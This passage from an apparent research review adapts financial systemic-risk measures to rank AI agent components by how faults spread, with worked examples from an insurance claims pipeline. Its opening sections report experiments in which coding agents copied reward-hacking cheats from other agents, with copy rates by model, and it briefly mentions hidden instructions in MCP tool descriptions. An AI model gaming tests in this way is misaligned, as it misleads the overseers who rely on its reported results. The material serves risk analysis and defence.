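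Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, the opposite of what complex contagion predicts and of what Banerjee and Moghaddas found. Vaid warns that the design had little power to detect a difference, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. The two studies also tracked the spread of different things. A weather forecast is only testimony, so it becomes more believable as more colleagues repeat it, whereas a cheat is working code that an agent can learn from seeing once.

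On a second problem, which accounted for a third of the network data, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though they used the same model and had the same numbers of neighbours as on the first problem. Some difference between the two problems mattered more than any feature of the network's shape.

Every agent in these networks saw exactly six neighbours, so the results can't show whether a cheating agent is more dangerous at a hub, where it has more connections than the others. No experiment of this size has yet compared a cheating agent at the centre of an uneven network of current models with one at the edge.

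### Susceptibility by model, by fault and by number of inputs

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports how susceptible different models are, and its results are a good argument against a team looking up its model's susceptibility in a published table. The researchers gave 14 models examples of code from an agent that had learned to cheat, then counted how often each model cheated in a similar way on a different task. One kind of cheat resembled ordinary test infrastructure, while the other looked out of place in a solution. The table gives results for seven of the models, each shown five examples.

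| Model | Copied the cheat that resembled test infrastructure | Copied the cheat that looked out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A model's developer does not predict how readily it copies cheats. Here a Claude model was among those that copied most and an OpenAI model hardly copied at all, while in Vaid's experiments the OpenAI models copied and the one Claude model never did. Two Claude Opus models in the same table differ nearly fivefold on the same cheat. The kind of cheat also matters, but the two kinds came from different source agents, so other features of the code may explain part of the gap. Hu and colleagues add that a model can have a low rate because it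 was unable to use the trick, not because it refused.

The chance that an agent adopts a fault can also change as the fault spreads. In chains of agents working on hard tasks, cheating sometimes continued after the original source was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common further along the chain, and justifications in the copied code became more frequent and more persuasive. An independent cascade model with fixed probabilities would underestimate this kind of spread. Across the full set of tasks, however, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating.

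The number of inputs an agent has can also affect how readily it copies them. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small model, mistral:7b, whether it would share a political post after a given number of its contacts had done so, repeating each question 200 times. The model shared the post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. It was as likely to share as not when about 6 of 20 contacts had shared, or between 12 and 18 of 152, so it followed neither a fixed number nor a fixed proportion. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared, the model shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

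Baumann and Starnini then replaced the language model with a table of these measured probabilities and simulated networks of 1,000 agents. The results closely matched full simulations that queried the model for every decision, apart from one or two posts that spread slightly earlier than predicted. This match is unsurprising, since the agents had no memory and responded only to what the table recorded. Leaving the number of contacts out of the table would cause no error on a network where every agent has the same number. On networks with hubs, where a ranking is supposed to help, it made the predicted share of agents reached wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average.

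A team therefore has to measure susceptibility on its own agents, separately for each model and each kind of fault, and with each agent's actual number of inputs. This is manageable for a small system. In the claims example, R, A and L each have two inputs, which can be faulty in three combinations, and C and P each have one. That makes 11 cases, or 2,200 runs at 200 runs per case, to test one kind of false claim. Testing a planted instruction would take another 2,200 runs, and so would testing a new version of the model.

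## Measures of systemic importance from finance

The contagion models above treat a component as either having a fault or not. This is too crude for banks, because a loss that takes a tenth of one bank's capital can ruin a weaker bank. Financial measures therefore account for how much loss each bank can absorb. Analysts can subtract losses from capital because both are amounts of money. AI agents have no debts, capital or share prices, so a team applying these measures to them has to find substitutes.

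| Family | What it needs in finance | Closest equivalent among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing models | Every debt between banks, and what each bank owns outside the network | Promised amounts of a limited resource, such as tool calls, and each component's slack |
| DebtRank | Loans between banks, and each bank's capital | How much a component's work suffers when one supplier fails |
| CoVaR and SRISK | Years of share prices | Incident logs |
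| The Basel score | Figures that banks report about their business | Counts of tasks, connections, permissions and substitutes |

The equivalents in the last column follow from how the measures work, not from tests on agents.

### Working out who can pay

A clearing model calculates what every bank can pay after one of them takes a loss. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that under mild conditions there is only one. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, use this form of the model:

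p(i) = min{owed(i), max[0, c(i) − x(i) + Σ p(j) × a(j, i)]}

Here p(i) is what bank i pays, owed(i) is its total debt, c(i) is what it owns outside the network, and x(i) is its loss. The term a(j, i) is the share of bank j's debts that it owes to bank i. Each bank pays in full if it can and otherwise pays whatever it has. An algorithm solves the equations by starting with every bank paying in full, recalculating what each bank can afford, and repeating the recalculation until the payments stop falling.

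In one of Glasserman and Young's examples, a central bank has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four smaller banks, so its capital, the difference between what it owns and what it owes, is 10. Each small bank has capital of 5. If the central bank loses 80, it has 70 left to cover debts of 140 and pays each creditor half of what it owes them. Each small bank receives 5 instead of 10, and the loss wipes out its capital. Any larger loss at the central bank makes all four insolvent.

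Glasserman and Young also derive a score that needs no map. The central bank can lose at most 150. Its own capital absorbs the first 10, and the other 140 falls on its creditors. It owes two-sevenths of its debts to other banks, so they can lose at most 40. The general formula, which they call the contagion index, is:

index(i) = w(i) × β(i) × [λ(i) − 1]

The bank's capital is w, the share of its debts owed to other banks is β, and its outside assets divided by its capital are λ. In the example, the index is 10 × 2/7 × 14 = 40. Whatever the shape of the network, losses on the bank's debts alone can't cause a group of other banks to fail if their combined capital exceeds the bank's index.

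For the 50 largest banks in European stress-test data from 2011, the index averaged 3.2 times a bank's own capital. Glasserman and Young calculated that links between banks would add at most 1.75% to expected losses if each bank had no more than a 1% chance of failing from its own losses. Even large bankruptcy costs raised this limit only to 4.2%. They argue that contagion does its serious damage through other channels, such as forced sales and lost confidence. They cite an estimate that about two-thirds of losses from counterparties' credit problems in 2007–09 came from falling valuations and the rest from actual defaults.

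None of these limits applies to a false claim spreading among agents. A debt is a fixed sum, so a debtor's creditors share its shortfall. The shares a(j, i) for any one debtor add up to at most 1, and the proofs depend on this. In the claims example, if the document store D supplies a false exclusion, the research agent R, the assessor A and the letter writer L each receive the whole of it. D's shares would then add up to 3, or to 1.5 if each reader adopted the error half the time. When the shares add up to more than 1, the total damage can grow at each step. Niu and colleagues' results depended on the same difference between splitting and copying.

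A clearing model could still work for shortages. Suppose a search service guarantees 60 calls a minute to a group of research agents and 40 to a group of fraud checkers, then loses half its capacity. If it rations calls in proportion to the guarantees, the research agents lose 30 calls a minute and the fraud checkers lose 20. Each group's slack, the number of calls it can lose without falling behind, corresponds to capital. If the research agents have a slack of 15 calls and the fraud checkers 20, only the research agents fall behind, and the team can use the model to trace the delay to whoever is waiting for their reports. The team would need to know the guaranteed amounts, how the service rations calls, and how much slack each group has.

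### DebtRank on the claims map

Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, wanted a measure that would register damage before any bank failed. They define the impact of bank i on bank j as the amount j has lent to i divided by j's capital, with a maximum of 1. If j has capital of 100 and has lent 20 to i, the impact is 0.2. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The starting bank has a distress level of 1, which means default, and all the others have 0.
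2. Each newly distressed bank passes distress to its creditors, equal to its own level times its impact on each of them. A creditor adds this to any distress it already has, up to a maximum of 1.
3. A bank that has passed on distress once becomes inactive. Its own level can still rise, but it passes on nothing more.
4. When no active bank remains, DebtRank is the sum of the distress levels, leaving out the initial distress and weighting each bank by its share of the total economic value.

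For the claims example, suppose the impact along every arrow is 0.5 and every component has a value of 1, so the scores are comparable with the earlier ones. If D fails, it passes 0.5 to each of R, A and L. R then passes 0.25 to the coordinator C, and A passes 0.25 to the payment agent P. C then passes 0.125 to each of A and L, which brings both to 0.625. A is already inactive, so P stays at 0.25. The levels of R, A, L, C and P add up to 2.25.

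D's Katz score was 2.31, because Katz centrality also counts the 0.0625 that would reach P by the longest route. The other six components score the same on both measures, so the ranking doesn't change. The gap widens when impacts are large. With an impact of 0.9 along every arrow, D's DebtRank is 4.52 and its Katz score is 6.43. DebtRank caps distress at 1, which accounts for much of the difference and brings D's DebtRank close to the expected spread of 4.53.

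### When passing distress on once is wrong

Battiston and colleagues included the third step because the calculation would otherwise count the same distress every time it came back around a loop. But under their rule, only the first distress to arrive matters, however small it is.

Suppose the impact of D on A is only 0.1, because the assessor rarely relies on the policy wording directly, and every other impact is 0.9. A receives 0.1 from D, passes 0.09 to P and becomes inactive. Two steps later, much more distress arrives through R and C and raises A to 0.83. P, the agent that pays out money, stays at 0.09 when it should be at about 0.75, so the score misses most of the effect on it.

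Agents that work in rounds will often break the rule that each agent passes on distress only once. An assessor might see a vague hint of a false exclusion in the first round, see it stated confidently in the third, and send out a new decision each time. The rule is more reasonable for a single false claim that an agent either repeats or ignores, since hearing the claim again does no further damage once the agent has accepted it. A team can avoid some of the problem by using an unrolled map, which has a separate copy of each agent for each round and lets each copy pass on distress once.

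Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) corrected the rule in a paper also titled *DebtRank*. Their banks pass on every new loss, but only the new part of it:

h(i, t+1) = min{1, h(i, t) + Σ W(j, i) × [h(j, t) − h(j, t−1)]}

Here h(i, t) is the distress of bank i at step t, and W(j, i) is the impact of j on i. In the claims example, D scores 2.31 with impacts of 0.5, the same as its Katz score, because none of the components it affects reaches the maximum. With impacts of 0.9, some reach it, and D scores 4.61. The corrected version never gives a smaller loss than the original, and both give the same loss when only one path leads from the starting bank to each of the others. For 183 European banks, the corrected losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as the original method's.

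The correction lets distress circulate in loops, so the outcome again depends on the largest eigenvalue. The shock dies away if this eigenvalue is below 1, and at least one bank defaults if it is above 1. *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) kept the original version, partly because it was still more widely used than the corrected one.

Both versions also assume that a bank at half its maximum distress passes on half as much as one in default. *Distress propagation in complex networks* (Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues, 2015) replaces h in the amount passed on with h × exp[α × (h − 1)]. When α is 0, this is the corrected DebtRank, and when α is very large, only defaults matter. At a distress level of 0.5, a bank passes on 0.5 if α is 0 and 0.18 if α is 2, before multiplying by the impact. A positive α is plausible for agents, since a slightly clumsy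 summary may do no harm while a badly wrong one can ruin everything that depends on it. The paper leaves α for regulators to estimate. A team would have to measure it by gradually worsening a component's output and recording what happened downstream.

### How much the scores depend on capital

Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to 22 of the largest borrowers from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes in 2008–10. The loans between these firms were confidential, so the team used the firms' shareholdings in one another at the end of 2007 as a stand-in. The average score rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at its peak. The shareholding data stayed the same throughout, and the scores rose because the firms' stock-market values fell, leaving them less capital to absorb losses.

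For agents, the equivalent of capital would be tolerance, meaning how much bad input a component can receive before its own output goes wrong. A team that guesses a component's tolerance is therefore guessing a large part of that component's score. A bank's capital absorbs losses from any source, but a component's tolerance varies with the kind of fault, as the experiments on copied cheating showed.

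The study's best evidence for a network measure is that DebtRank's correlation with firm size was always below 0.4, so it did not simply rank firms by size. Its ranking was similar to those from three other measures, including eigenvector centrality, but only DebtRank gave a clear warning well before the peak. A team choosing eight components to watch would gain little from that warning, because it needs the order of the components, not the overall level of their scores.

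In *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young (2016) reviewed the wider literature and found no compelling empirical link between traditional network measures and financial stability. They blamed part of the difficulty on missing data.

### Using prices when the debts are secret

Economists who can't see the debts between banks often use share prices instead. Marginal expected shortfall (MES) is a firm's average return on days when the market falls sharply, for example by more than 2%. SRISK uses it to estimate how much capital a firm would lack in a crisis:

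SRISK = max{0, k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − LRMES)}

Equity is the firm's stock-market value, k is the share of assets that regulators require as capital, and LRMES is the fraction of its equity the firm would lose if the market fell by more than 40% in six months. Such crashes are too rare to measure LRMES directly, so analysts approximate it as 1 − exp(18 × MES). For example, if a firm's shares lose an average of 3% on bad days, the formula gives a loss of 42% in a crisis. A firm with debts of 900 and equity of 100 would then have equity of about 58. If k is 8%, it would need about 77, so its SRISK is about 18.

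CoVaR is based on value at risk, the loss that a firm or market exceeds only in, say, the worst 1% of weeks. ΔCoVaR, the version used for ranking, compares the financial system's value at risk when one firm is in distress with its value at risk when that firm is in its normal state.

Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*, applied MES, SRISK and ΔCoVaR to large US financial firms from 2000 to 2010. On most days, no firm was in the top ten on all three measures. MES rankings were close to rankings by beta, which measures how strongly a share moves with the market. SRISK closely followed firms' debts, and ΔCoVaR closely followed each firm's own value at risk. A single factor of this kind explained between 83% and 100% of the variation in the scores, so the three measures added little to these simpler ones.

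Nobody could tell which of the three rankings was right because, as Benoit and colleagues point out, no one can measure afterwards how much one firm contributed to the risk of the whole system. A team that runs agents is better placed to check a ranking because it can test its components directly.

Danielsson, James and colleagues (2011), in *Model Risk of Systemic Risk Models*, found that MES and CoVaR depend so heavily on the choice of statistical model that their signal is "highly unreliable". Part of the difficulty with any such measure is that extreme events are rare. CoVaR's inventors used a 1% threshold on 25 years of weekly data, which left only about 13 extreme weeks.

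Löffler and Raupach (2015), in *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, identified a problem that would remain even with unlimited data: a bank can make the system riskier and improve its own score. Their formula for ΔCoVaR, in the simplest case, is:

ΔCoVaR(i) = constant × cov(system, i) / sd(i)

The numerator is the covariance between the system's returns and bank i's, and the denominator is the standard deviation of bank i's returns. Suppose there are ten banks of equal size, and each bank's return is the sum of a common movement and a movement of its own, both with a standard deviation of 1%. If the standard deviation of one bank's own movement doubles to 2%, the standard deviation of the whole system's returns rises by 1.4%, but that bank's ΔCoVaR falls by about a fifth because the extra noise raises the denominator more than the numerator.

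They also found that ΔCoVaR tends to give low scores to banks that infect others. The published version, *Pitfalls in the Use of Systemic Risk Measures* (2018), reports that a change at one bank can raise its competitors' scores more than its own.

Supporters can reply that in Benoit and colleagues' data, all three measures rose for Lehman Brothers from around 2006, two years before it collapsed, and SRISK rose most. The measures also need only public data, and the Federal Reserve was monitoring them. Benoit, Colliard and colleagues (2015) say in *Where the Risks Lie* that market-based measures could support more efficient regulation, although no particular theory connects them to the sources of risk. Löffler and Raupach concede that a low score for a bank that spreads trouble to others isn't always a mistake, since a regulator might do better to strengthen the banks likely to be affected.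 These are good reasons to watch the measures over time, but they do little to defend the rankings.

### Incident logs in place of prices

Agents have no share prices, and a long history would be of limited use anyway, because a new model or set of instructions can change how an agent behaves overnight. The nearest substitute is a log of incidents. A team could give each component this score:

Δ(i) = P(bad outcome, given an incident at i) − P(bad outcome, given no incident at i)

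Suppose the insurer finds that 50% of claims with an incident at the research agent end in a wrong payment, compared with 5% of other claims. The research agent's score is the difference, 45 percentage points. If the 50% comes from 20 wrong payments in 40 incidents, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 34% to 66%. If it comes from two in four, the interval runs from 7% to 93%, and the score is too imprecise to use for ranking. A company with tens of thousands of agent runs a week may collect enough incidents at the components it uses often, but it will still have very few at those it rarely uses.

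A simple form of Löffler and Raupach's problem arises here. Suppose a component has 20 incidents in a month, 10 of which lead to wrong payments. If it then develops 80 harmless faults as well, the share of incidents followed by a wrong payment falls from 50% to 10%, and the component looks much safer even though it still causes 10 wrong payments a month. Counting the bad outcomes that follow a component's incidents, rather than measuring their share, avoids this problem.

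Neither version of the score distinguishes one agent causing another's failure from both failing because they share a model. Recording the order of events would help, as it did with Hines and colleagues' simulated power outages. Incident logs also over-represent failures that people notice. Customers complain about wrong payments, so P's incidents get recorded, while a misleading paragraph in D may go unnoticed for months. A team should therefore probably use incident scores to decide which components to test first, and not as a final ranking.

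### The Basel score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, takes a much plainer approach. Its score for global systemically important banks uses no simulation of contagion and no share prices. In the version it revised in 2018, the score has five categories with equal weights of 20%:

| Category | Indicators and their weights | Possible equivalent for agents |
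|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | Tasks handled |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, and securities issued (6.67% each) | Arrows in and out |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients and payments processed (6.67% each), underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) | Tasks that would stop if the component failed |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets without a market price, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) | Tools and permissions |
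| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and foreign liabilities (10% each) | Traffic with systems outside the organisation |

For each indicator, the Committee divides a bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks. It then takes the weighted average and expresses it in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank that accounts for 3% of every total scores 300. Banks that score at least 130 are on the list, and their score places them in a bucket that sets how much extra capital they must hold, as a share of their risk-weighted assets:

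| Score | Extra capital |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The score is meant to reflect how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. The equal weights are a policy choice, not an estimate from past crises. Because the score is a share, it does not measure the overall level of danger. If every bank doubled its business, no score would change. Banks can also trim the reported figures used to calculate it. Still, the calculation is easy to follow, and a team that runs agents could copy it in a spreadsheet.

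Substitutability may be the most useful category to borrow, because a dependency map doesn't show whether a component has a replacement. Suppose 60 of every 100 claims end in a payment, and the insurer can replace any component within minutes except the document store (D) and the payment agent (P), which have no replacement. Losing D would stop all 100 claims and losing P would stop 60, so D accounts for 62.5% of the combined 160 and P for 37.5%. If the insurer averages these figures with each component's share of the arrow ends on the map, D scores 41%, P scores 22%, and R, C and A score 9% each. P now ranks second, although it was at or near the bottom on almost every position-based measure.

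A few banks dominate services such as holding assets for clients, so the Basel Committee caps the substitutability category score at 500 basis points before weighting it. Without the cap, one such service could determine a bank's bucket. A team ranking AI components might leave this score uncapped, since an irreplaceable component that all the others depend on may deserve to dominate the ranking.

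### Applying the ideas to agents

The most thorough attempt to adapt bank regulation to AI agents is a theory paper. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They start from the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, which multiplies the chance of default, the share of the loan lost and the amount at stake. For an agent, this becomes:

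expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how far the harm extends. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance at each step. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance per step has an 18% chance of at least one harmful action over 200 steps. Nagaraj and Lee warn that the three factors tend to rise together, so multiplying their averages can understate the harm.

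Some argue that nothing in an agent deployment can serve the role that capital serves in finance, for three reasons. Harms have no common unit, because there is no defensible way to convert a leaked record into a sum of money. Safeguards are not interchangeable, since a team can't use spare review time to make actions reversible. And some harm can't be undone, so a reserve could not make up for it. This argument is persuasive for leaks and wrong payments, but less so for shortages, where spare calls do offset lost calls one for one.

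The paper concludes from this that only prevention works against irreversible harm, and that no amount of detection can replace it. The proof assumes that review can't intercept an irreversible action. That is true of an audit after the event, but a review can intercept the action if an insurer requires a person to approve each payment before P sends it. The result therefore supports placing reviews before irreversible steps and doesn't count against reviews in general.

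For practical use, Nagaraj and Lee propose a register that sorts agents into tiers by how independently they act, how reversible their actions are and how far the effects reach. All the numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating them from real deployments as the central open problem. They give no evidence that the tiers would identify the agents that do the most damage.

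*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also borrows the idea of systemic risk from finance. It uses invented scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system to classify what could go wrong, such as trading agents all following the same strategy. The classification can help a team choose which failures its ranking should account for, but the paper provides no data for the ranking.

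*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments that put groups of agents in simulated bank runs, debt renewals and crowdfunding campaigns, where each agent's decision changes the financial conditions that the others face. Collective failures occurred across several families of models. The experiments measure how fragile a group is, so they don't test whether any score would find the agent that matters most. But they do show agents bringing down a shared system by reacting to its condition, as lenders did after Lehman failed. A dependency map would therefore have to include the shared balance or queue as a separate component.

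## Finding shared dependencies that the map of messages leaves out

The assessor (A) and the letter writer (L) in the claims example never send each other anything, so no arrow joins them on the map. But if both run on the same language model, an outage at its host stops both at once. If a new version of that model misreads a common policy exclusion, A refuses valid claims and L writes letters defending the refusals. Components have a common exposure when they rely on the same thing and can fail together without passing anything to one another.

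| Shared service | How agents that rely on it fail together | Where a team can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | They stop, or make the same mistake | Configuration files and the model provider's bills |
| Hosting or network provider | They become unreachable | Network addresses and hosting bills |
| Login service | They lose access to their tools | Settings for passwords and access tokens |
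| Retrieval index, which picks the passages an agent reads | They miss the same document or read the same outdated one | Search settings in each agent's code |
| Software library | One flaw exposes them all to the same attack | The list of packages each program installs |

Libraries are easy to overlook because nobody chooses them for the system as a whole. Guo and colleagues surveyed Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and found that those written in Java overwhelmingly used the Spring framework. They warn that a Spring vulnerability like SpringShell could spread widely among these servers.

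### What correlation does to a fleet

Suppose each of N agents fails on a task with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two agents' failures. At 0 the failures are unrelated, and at 1 the agents always fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of agents that are right, which is also the variance of the share that fail:

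variance = [p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from the variance of the total number of failures. Each of the N agents contributes p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1 − p). Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the share of agents that fail. As N grows, the agents' own contribution shrinks towards zero, while the pairs' combined contribution approaches ρp(1 − p).

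If each agent fails 5% of the time, the standard deviation of the failed share, in percentage points, is:

| Number of agents | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 11.9 |

A correlation of 0.3 can arise, for example, when a shared service fails on 1.6% of tasks and takes all 100 agents down with it, while on the other tasks each agent fails independently 3.5% of the time. Each agent still fails 5% of the time overall, so a team that tracked only average error rates would miss the problem. But 20 or more agents would fail together about once in 64 tasks, compared with less than once in a million if failures were independent. A team that set its number of reviewers by the average would have too few for those tasks.

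Dividing N by the second bracket in the formula gives the effective number of independent agents. For 100 agents with a correlation ρ of 0.3, this number is about 3.3, and adding agents cannot raise it above 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for panels of AI judges.

### Adding the shared service to the map

One remedy is to treat the shared service as a component. If all five agents in the claims example run on one model, M, the insurer adds M to the map with an arrow to each agent. With an adoption probability of 0.5 on every arrow, M has an expected spread of 3.10, compared with 2.16 for the document store (D), which previously ranked first. For an outage with no backup model, the insurer should set the probabilities on M's arrows to 1, which gives an expected spread of 5.

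The independent cascade uses a separate coin toss for each arrow, but a flaw in M may affect all five agents or none, so M's arrows need to share one toss. This change lowers the expected spread to 2.5 but raises the chance that all five agents are affected from 16% to 50%. A ranking by average damage would not show this difference, so a team should also record the worst case for each shared service.

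If the insurer moves the assessor and the payment agent (P) to a second model, M's expected spread (again with separate coins) falls only from 3.10 to 2.25, because M's mistakes can still reach both agents through the coordinator's messages.

Shared sources also weaken approval rules. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. In its example, an action needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of the reviewers read the same outdated monitoring data. That one fault reaches enough reviewers to approve the action, even if each runs on a different model. The paper proves that adding reviewers can't raise this number while the rule still requires three approvals. To raise it, the team has to give the reviewers separate sources or change the rule.

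The count also depends on how far upstream the map goes. One fault can mislead two reviewers who use different interfaces if both interfaces query the same database, but a map that leaves out the database would show that two faults are needed. Adding missing dependencies can lower the count but never raise it, so an incomplete map can make an approval rule look safer than it is. He and Yu support the method with proofs and simulations, and provide 120 tasks for testing it on real models.

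### Measuring concentration

The other remedy is to leave the map alone and measure how concentrated each kind of dependency is. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market:

HHI = Σ s(i)²

Here s(i) is the share of components that rely on provider i. The index is 1 if everything relies on one provider and 1/n if n providers have equal shares. If three of the insurer's agents use one model and two use another, the index is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In a large fleet, the index is roughly the chance that two agents picked at random rely on the same provider.

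The index can be used to estimate the average correlation in the variance formula. If agents with the same provider fail with correlation r and all other pairs fail independently, the average correlation in a large fleet is about r × HHI. Nagaraj and Lee propose tracking such an index over shared models, prompts and tools.

A team needs a separate index for each kind of service, because agents on five different models may still use one login service. The index describes the whole fleet, so it can't be used to rank components, but the shares used to calculate it can. The index also doesn't account for whether a provider has a replacement, which the Basel score for banks covers under substitutability.

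### Concentration among public MCP servers

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, applied the index to public MCP servers that agents use over the internet:

1. Sohail took all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers. The Smithery sample had 50 servers from each of three levels of popularity.
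2. Sohail tried to connect to all 179, and 76 responded.
3. For each of the 76, Sohail looked up which company's network the address belonged to.
4. Where a server listed its tools without a login, a scanner checked the descriptions for hidden instructions to agents.

Of the 76 servers, 65 were on Cloudflare's network, which gives a concentration index of 0.736. Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

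However, 56 of the 76 came from Smithery, and all 56 used the same Smithery web domain. Sohail points out that the mix of registries inflates Smithery's share of the sample, but doesn't recalculate the index. If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, as the shared domain suggests, only 9 of the other 20 are. The index for those 20 would then be about 0.28.

| Servers counted | Share on Cloudflare | Index |
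|---|---|---|
| All 76 | 86% | 0.74 |
| All 76, with the two registries weighted equally | 73% | 0.54 |
| The 20 from the official registry | 45% | 0.28 |

Cloudflare also has a large share of the ordinary web. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) used January 2026 data to match about 1.4 million website address records to network owners. Cloudflare had 40.0% and Amazon 16.9%, and the published shares imply a concentration index of about 0.19. Small samples tend to give higher values, and random samples of 20 of these records would average about 0.23. So outside Smithery, Sohail's sample gives little reason to think that MCP servers are more concentrated than websites in general.

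Sohail gives the measurement date as June 2025 but cites a 2026 version of the scanner, so the date may be wrong. The sample is also small compared with the estimate Padilla cites of more than 21,000 internet-facing MCP servers in May 2026.

The study provides firmer evidence of a different shared dependency. Smithery puts all the servers it hosts behind one central login service. If that service failed, agents could not start sessions with any of the 56 servers, whichever network they were on. An index of network owners would not show this dependency.

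Sohail also could not scan 63 of the 76 servers (83%) because they required a login before listing their tools. Another six connections failed, and the remaining seven servers passed the scan. Requiring a login is good security, but it means a team needs an account before it can check a server's tool descriptions. Smithery accounts for 53 of the 63 servers that required a login, so the 83% also depends on the mix of registries.

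### A risk that numbers cannot dilute

Nagaraj and Lee prove that a common shock keeps a fleet's risk from falling below a certain level, however large the fleet grows. In their model, each agent's harm is the sum of a shock that hits every agent and a harm specific to that agent. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst 5% of cases.

In their illustration, the shock has a 3% chance of occurring and adds 1 unit of harm per agent, and each agent's own harm averages 0.15, so expected harm is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18 per agent. In a very large fleet, the agents' own harm averages out to 0.15 in every case. The worst 5% of cases are the 3% with the shock, where harm is 1.15, and another 2% without it, where harm is 0.15. Their average is (3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15)/5 = 0.75, over four times the expected harm. If the shock could not occur, the average for the worst 5% would be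 0.15.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. Their proof is sound, but they assume that a shock hits every agent. Data are needed to determine how often a shared model produces such shocks.

Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates a market in which AI agents manage many clients' investments. His formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers allows for agreement between providers as well as within them. For a large number of clients, it is:

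effective number = 1 / {(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × HHI]}

Here h is the share of variation in agents' views that comes from the individual client, and c is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all providers' models. Kohli assumes h is 0.4, takes a c of 0.48 from earlier research, and uses an HHI of 0.66 based on chatbot usage in September 2026. The result is about 2.0, however many clients there are. Even if the HHI fell to zero, the result would rise only to 3.5, because the views of different providers' models would still be correlated.

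Kohli then fed false information to one provider's agents for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when the provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When every provider's agents received the false information, prices fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, regardless of how the agents were divided among providers. Using several providers therefore limits the damage from a fault in one of them, but not from a faulty news feed that they all use.

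Across simulated markets, the HHI, a measure of concentration, explained none of the variation in the severity of the worst market-wide sell-offs. Splitting clients among ten equal providers made no measurable difference either. The selling came mainly from automated risk rules that made many agents sell at the same moment. Varying the settings of those rules reduced the worst sell-offs by 52%.

This qualifies Nagaraj and Lee's advice, because the shared dependency that matters most may be a rule or threshold the team itself wrote. A team could add such rules to the map as it would a shared model. But the agents in Kohli's simulation follow fixed formulas, so the simulation can't show how often real language models make the same mistake.

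### How often different models make the same mistake

The largest comparison of errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

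Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on the same questions. Still, a team that replaces two weak models from different companies with two strong ones shouldn't assume that the new models' errors are independent.

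A majority vote helps less when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer.

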